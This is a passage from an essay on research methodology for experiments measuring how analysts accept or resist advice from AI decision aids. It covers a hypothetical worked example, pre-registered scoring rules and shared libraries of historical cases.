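A small set of cases can still support a fair comparison. If a researcher randomly gives half the analysts an aid that explains its advice and the other half one that does not, a difference between the groups is good evidence about the effect of explanations in those cases. The small number of cases still limits how well the result generalizes to others.

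### One experiment scored three ways

Suppose forty analysts each take the same eight cases, making 320 trials, and the aid is right in four cases and wrong in the other four. In 80 trials the aid is right and the analyst's first answer is wrong, and the analyst switches to the aid's answer in 48 of these (60 per cent). In 100 trials the aid is wrong and the analyst's first answer is right, and the analyst keeps that answer in 65 of these (65 per cent). In the other 140 trials the analyst and the aid agree from the start.

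Suppose newly released documents reverse the accepted answer to one of the four cases in which the aid had seemed wrong. That case supplied 25 of the 100 trials. In 15 of them the analyst kept the initial answer, and these now count as failures to accept correct advice. In the other 10 the analyst switched to the aid's answer, and these now count as successes instead of mistakes.

| How the results are scored | Aid right, analyst first wrong: switched | Aid wrong, analyst first right: held |
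|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 48 of 80 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| One case's answer reversed | 58 of 105 (55%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Original answers, case recognised | Not in this example | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Original answers, case not recognised | Not in this example | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The reversal changes neither rate by much, but it widens the gap between them from 5 points to more than 11. A researcher using the original answers might conclude that analysts handle good and bad advice about equally well, but the same behaviour scored against the revised answers suggests that they are too reluctant to take good advice.

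Recognition makes a bigger difference. Suppose that, in the original answers, 40 of the 100 trials with wrong advice came from analysts who recognised the case, and that they held in 38 of them. Analysts who did not recognise the case held in only 27 of the other 60, so they gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it, which the overall figure of 65 per cent does not show.

The medical experiment produced a very similar split. Chanda and colleagues used the same two measures and found that physicians switched to right advice in 64.3 per cent of the relevant trials and resisted wrong advice in 64.6 per cent. The second rate came from only 48 of the study's 736 decisions, and it hides a large difference within them. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 trials when they thought that none of the sources the AI cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when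 they thought at least one did.

In the invented example, 45 per cent is still not a reliable estimate of how all the analysts would behave without prior knowledge, because those who recognise old cases may be more experienced and might have resisted more of the wrong advice even without recognising the cases.

The experiment would also show little about how often analysts resist bad advice in general, only that they sometimes do and sometimes do not. Suppose each of the four cases with wrong advice supplied 25 trials, and analysts resisted the advice in 15, 24, 20 and 6 of them. Treating these as 100 independent trials with 65 successes gives the usual 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 74 per cent. Treating the four cases as a sample of possible cases gives an interval from about 16 per cent up to the maximum of 100.

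### Rules to fix before the results arrive

Researchers should settle the scoring standard before the first analyst opens a file, because someone who has already seen both sets of figures can choose the answer that makes the better story, perhaps without meaning to. For each case, a dated plan should state the exact question, the accepted answer and the documents that support it. It should also specify whether the main score uses the known outcome, the warranted judgement or an official verdict, and how to treat an estimate of exactly 50 per cent from an aid or analyst.

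The plan should also list the other defensible answers. A reasonable rule is to include an answer if a released document or a published historical argument supports it and the other evidence does not rule it out. The researcher should publish the results under each answer. One disputed case gives two sets of results and three give up to eight, so a range is easier to read than many tables. The dispute does not matter for this purpose if the main conclusion holds across the range, but if the conclusion depends on one answer, readers need to know which.

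Some cases will be too uncertain to score. The plan should exclude them in advance, because dropping a case after seeing how analysts did on it is another way to choose the result.

The researcher has to decide beforehand whether a vague feeling that "this ended in war" counts as recognising a case, and then publish separate results for trials in which the participant recognised the case, partly recognised it or did not recognise it. The report should also include results for all participants, since removing those who knew the case changes the makeup of the sample. Every percentage should appear with its number of trials, because 38 of 40 and 19 of 20 are both 95 per cent, but the result from 40 trials deserves more confidence.

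The most useful single table would count every combination of right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and right or wrong final answer, separately for each case. Readers of the West Point study could have calculated both reliance measures from such a table. Where answers are probabilities, the anonymous records should keep the actual figures and the exact text of the advice. Someone could then rescore the experiment decades later if an archive revealed another surprise like the short-range warheads in Cuba.

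Sharing materials would also help with the shortage of cases. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run controlled trials of human work with AI. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation systems that track versions. With a shared library of historical cases, several teams could each build a few files and use all of them. A version number would show which documents and answers an experiment used.

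If the case library were open to everyone, its cases would soon stop being useful as tests, because analysts could read them and developers could train models on them. The library's builders could publish the rules, the scores and the reasons for each answer, but give the complete files only to researchers who agree not to post them. They should also hold some cases back until the earlier ones are too well known to use.
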